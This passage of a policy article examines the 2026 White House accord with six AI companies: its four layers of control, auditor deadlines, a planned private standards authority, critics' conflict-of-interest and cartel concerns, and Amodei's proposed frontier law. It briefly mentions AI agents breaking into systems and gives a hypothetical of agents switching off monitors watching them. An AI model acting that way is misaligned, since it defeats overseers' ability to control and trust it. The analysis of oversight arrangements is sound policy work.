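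On the other hand, the SEC protects members from FINRA. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion could have destroyed the firm before that review. A private AI authority would have no equivalent of the SEC to correct its mistakes, and it would lack the protection from antitrust suits that FINRA gets from government supervision.

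### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The document is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

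The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, which reports of the signing called xAI and the White House later listed as SpaceX. They overlap only partly with the members of other joint efforts:

| Company | Frontier Model Forum | Planned standards authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Members | Setting it up | Signed |
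| Meta | Member | Probably outside the first assessments | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Members | No reported role | Did not sign |
| Nvidia, Musk's company | Not members | No reported role | Signed |

Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord although both had reportedly opposed the draft executive order. One likely reason is that the accord gives the government no new powers.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

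1. *Internal controls* monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. *An independent outside auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls work.
4. *An independent committee of the board of directors* receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

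The clause on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed several break-ins by AI agents. Public pressure was also growing. 73% of Americans polled that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but made their promises anyway. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not suggest any members.

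The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the government's AI task force met the six companies, and that evening the White House published the deadlines they had agreed. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
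| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Outsiders can easily check some of these steps, such as whether each company has named an auditor by New Year's Day. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies did not promise to publish the auditors' findings. The board meeting is only an aim. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House phrase "minimum internal standards", which does not make clear whether all six companies will use the same minimum or each will choose its own.

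The task force may become more important than the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the SEC and so knows how a government agency supervises a private regulator. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission and one of the task force's vice chairs, has questioned the companies' motives for wanting antitrust protection. If the companies have to meet these officials regularly, they will find it harder to miss a deadline quietly.

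### Who would decide that a shared problem is serious

Neither the accord nor the reported plan for the authority sets out how companies would agree on how serious a problem is. For example, if agents at two of the six companies each switched off a monitor that was watching them but did no further damage, one company's safety team could call this severe and the other's could call it a minor bug.

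Under the accord, each team reports to its own board committee, which makes sure the company fixes the problem. The first company might stop using the agent for a month, while the second might change one line of code the same afternoon. Each could say it had kept its promise. Nothing requires them to compare the two cases, although the six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings would be the obvious place to write a common severity scale, but the accord doesn't mention one.

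An outside auditor would not necessarily resolve the difference, because auditors assess whether a company's controls work. Both companies' auditors could truthfully report that their client had noticed the fault and fixed it. The six companies could also hire their auditors to rate a sample of each other's cases. If both auditors rated the same 50 incidents, the companies would learn how far apart their standards are.

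According to the published accounts, the authority would set rules for *how* companies report incidents. None of the accounts mentions severity levels or anything a company must do after reporting. If the authority also defined which incidents companies must report, it would come closer to a common standard for how serious a problem is. Without such a definition, the second company might consider its case too minor to report, and the authority might never hear of it.

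Hassabis's original proposal is more definite about new models than about problems that affect many companies at once. An outside standards body would test new models, and once its tests became compulsory, a model that failed could not go on sale in the United States. For shared problems, the proposal allows for a coordinated slowdown if "the seriousness of the situation demands" one, but leaves open who would judge this, by what vote, and when the slowdown would end. A body that had to settle these points during a crisis would probably spend the first weeks arguing about procedure.

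### Conflict of interest

Critics object that the companies would write the rules for their own products and pay the people who enforce them. Stan reported that Bill Gates called self-regulation inadequate for AI in September. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. 李 cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that such bodies solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create organisations mainly to respond to public worry.

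Defenders can reply that a private authority may be the only joint body that can start in 2027, because the White House wants companies to police themselves and Congress has moved slowly. The companies also have most of the expertise and computing power that the tests require. FINRA also gets its money from the industry it oversees, and its by-laws require more governors from outside that industry than from inside it.

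This reply works only if the authority can survive offending the companies that pay for it. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each paid a third of the budget, any of them could withhold its share after a bad rating. The founders could prevent this by paying five years' fees in advance. INPO has shown that an industry body can give its members very bad grades, but at Peach Bottom the grades did not change the company's behaviour for years.

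### Barriers to smaller rivals

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Smaller companies have a similar complaint about the government. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that they were unhappy with a voluntary federal framework whose rules they could not see.

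Rules that apply equally to all companies take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If tests, audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on them, while one with $100 million spends 10%.

Hassabis would address this by exempting every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Any company could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and he expects the title to be prestigious. The exemption protects most small companies, but not one that has just caught up and is therefore the biggest threat to the founders. Revenue-based fees, like FINRA's, would help that company with the cost. Giving it a seat on the committee that sets the thresholds would help with Gomez's other concern, because the founders could otherwise choose benchmarks that suit their own models.

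### Audits that nobody has defined

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that checks companies' security and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but points out that it does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

Desai gives the example of a company that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls and agrees with it on a narrow scope. The firm reports no problems. Customers may take this as approval of the whole system, although the audit left out the biggest risks. It would be worse if the same firm had helped to design the controls. Desai wants auditors to disclose such relationships, use set criteria and have others review the quality of their work. The problem she describes is real, though her own firm sells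 audits and would probably gain from such rules.

Accounting had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set up a board to inspect the auditors.

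The planned authority could do part of this job for AI, because it would set the qualifications for auditors. But the six companies promised to hire auditors by 31 December, and the authority may not exist by then, so the first auditors may start work before it has set those qualifications.

One can still defend hiring auditors now, because nobody knows yet how best to audit a company for alignment problems, and people will learn faster by trying than by waiting for a perfect standard. The companies could limit the damage from bad early audits by giving them one-year contracts and publishing what each audit covered and left out.

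### "Regulatory capture" and Amodei's proposed law

In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went beyond self-regulation and outlined a law for frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too risky. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

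Amodei's plan would settle more than the accord or the planned authority would, because the government would decide whether a danger was serious enough to stop training, and the company would have to obey. The wait would also give evaluators time to find and rate problems in a new model before it influenced its successor. The plan would still need written criteria for "too risky", or the decision might depend on who held office.

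Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. On this view, Anthropic can afford evaluators and delays, and wants a law that would slow down competitors that can't. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies in other industries have sometimes welcomed rules that kept out smaller ones.

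The best reply is that the law would bind Anthropic first, since it is one of the few companies with models strong enough for the waiting period to matter. Capture is also a greater danger in the arrangement the administration prefers, where companies write their own standards and need no outside approval. Critics could test Amodei's sincerity by asking whether Anthropic would accept evaluators chosen by the government, or thresholds that affected only the largest companies.

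Another worry is that the government would abuse its new powers. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this action implicitly threatens every future frontier model and makes the government's voluntary programmes voluntary in name only. If the think tank is right, companies may already be complying with the accord partly out of fear.

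Writing from the opposite side of politics, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord's self-regulation as a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. Private standards can change quickly when models do, and an official cannot use them to punish a company for its politics. A law could offer some of the same protection if it required the government to publish its reasons for blocking a training run and let the company appeal to a court within days. Brokers can already appeal against FINRA's decisions, but Anthropic's customers had to wait until 1 July for its models to return.
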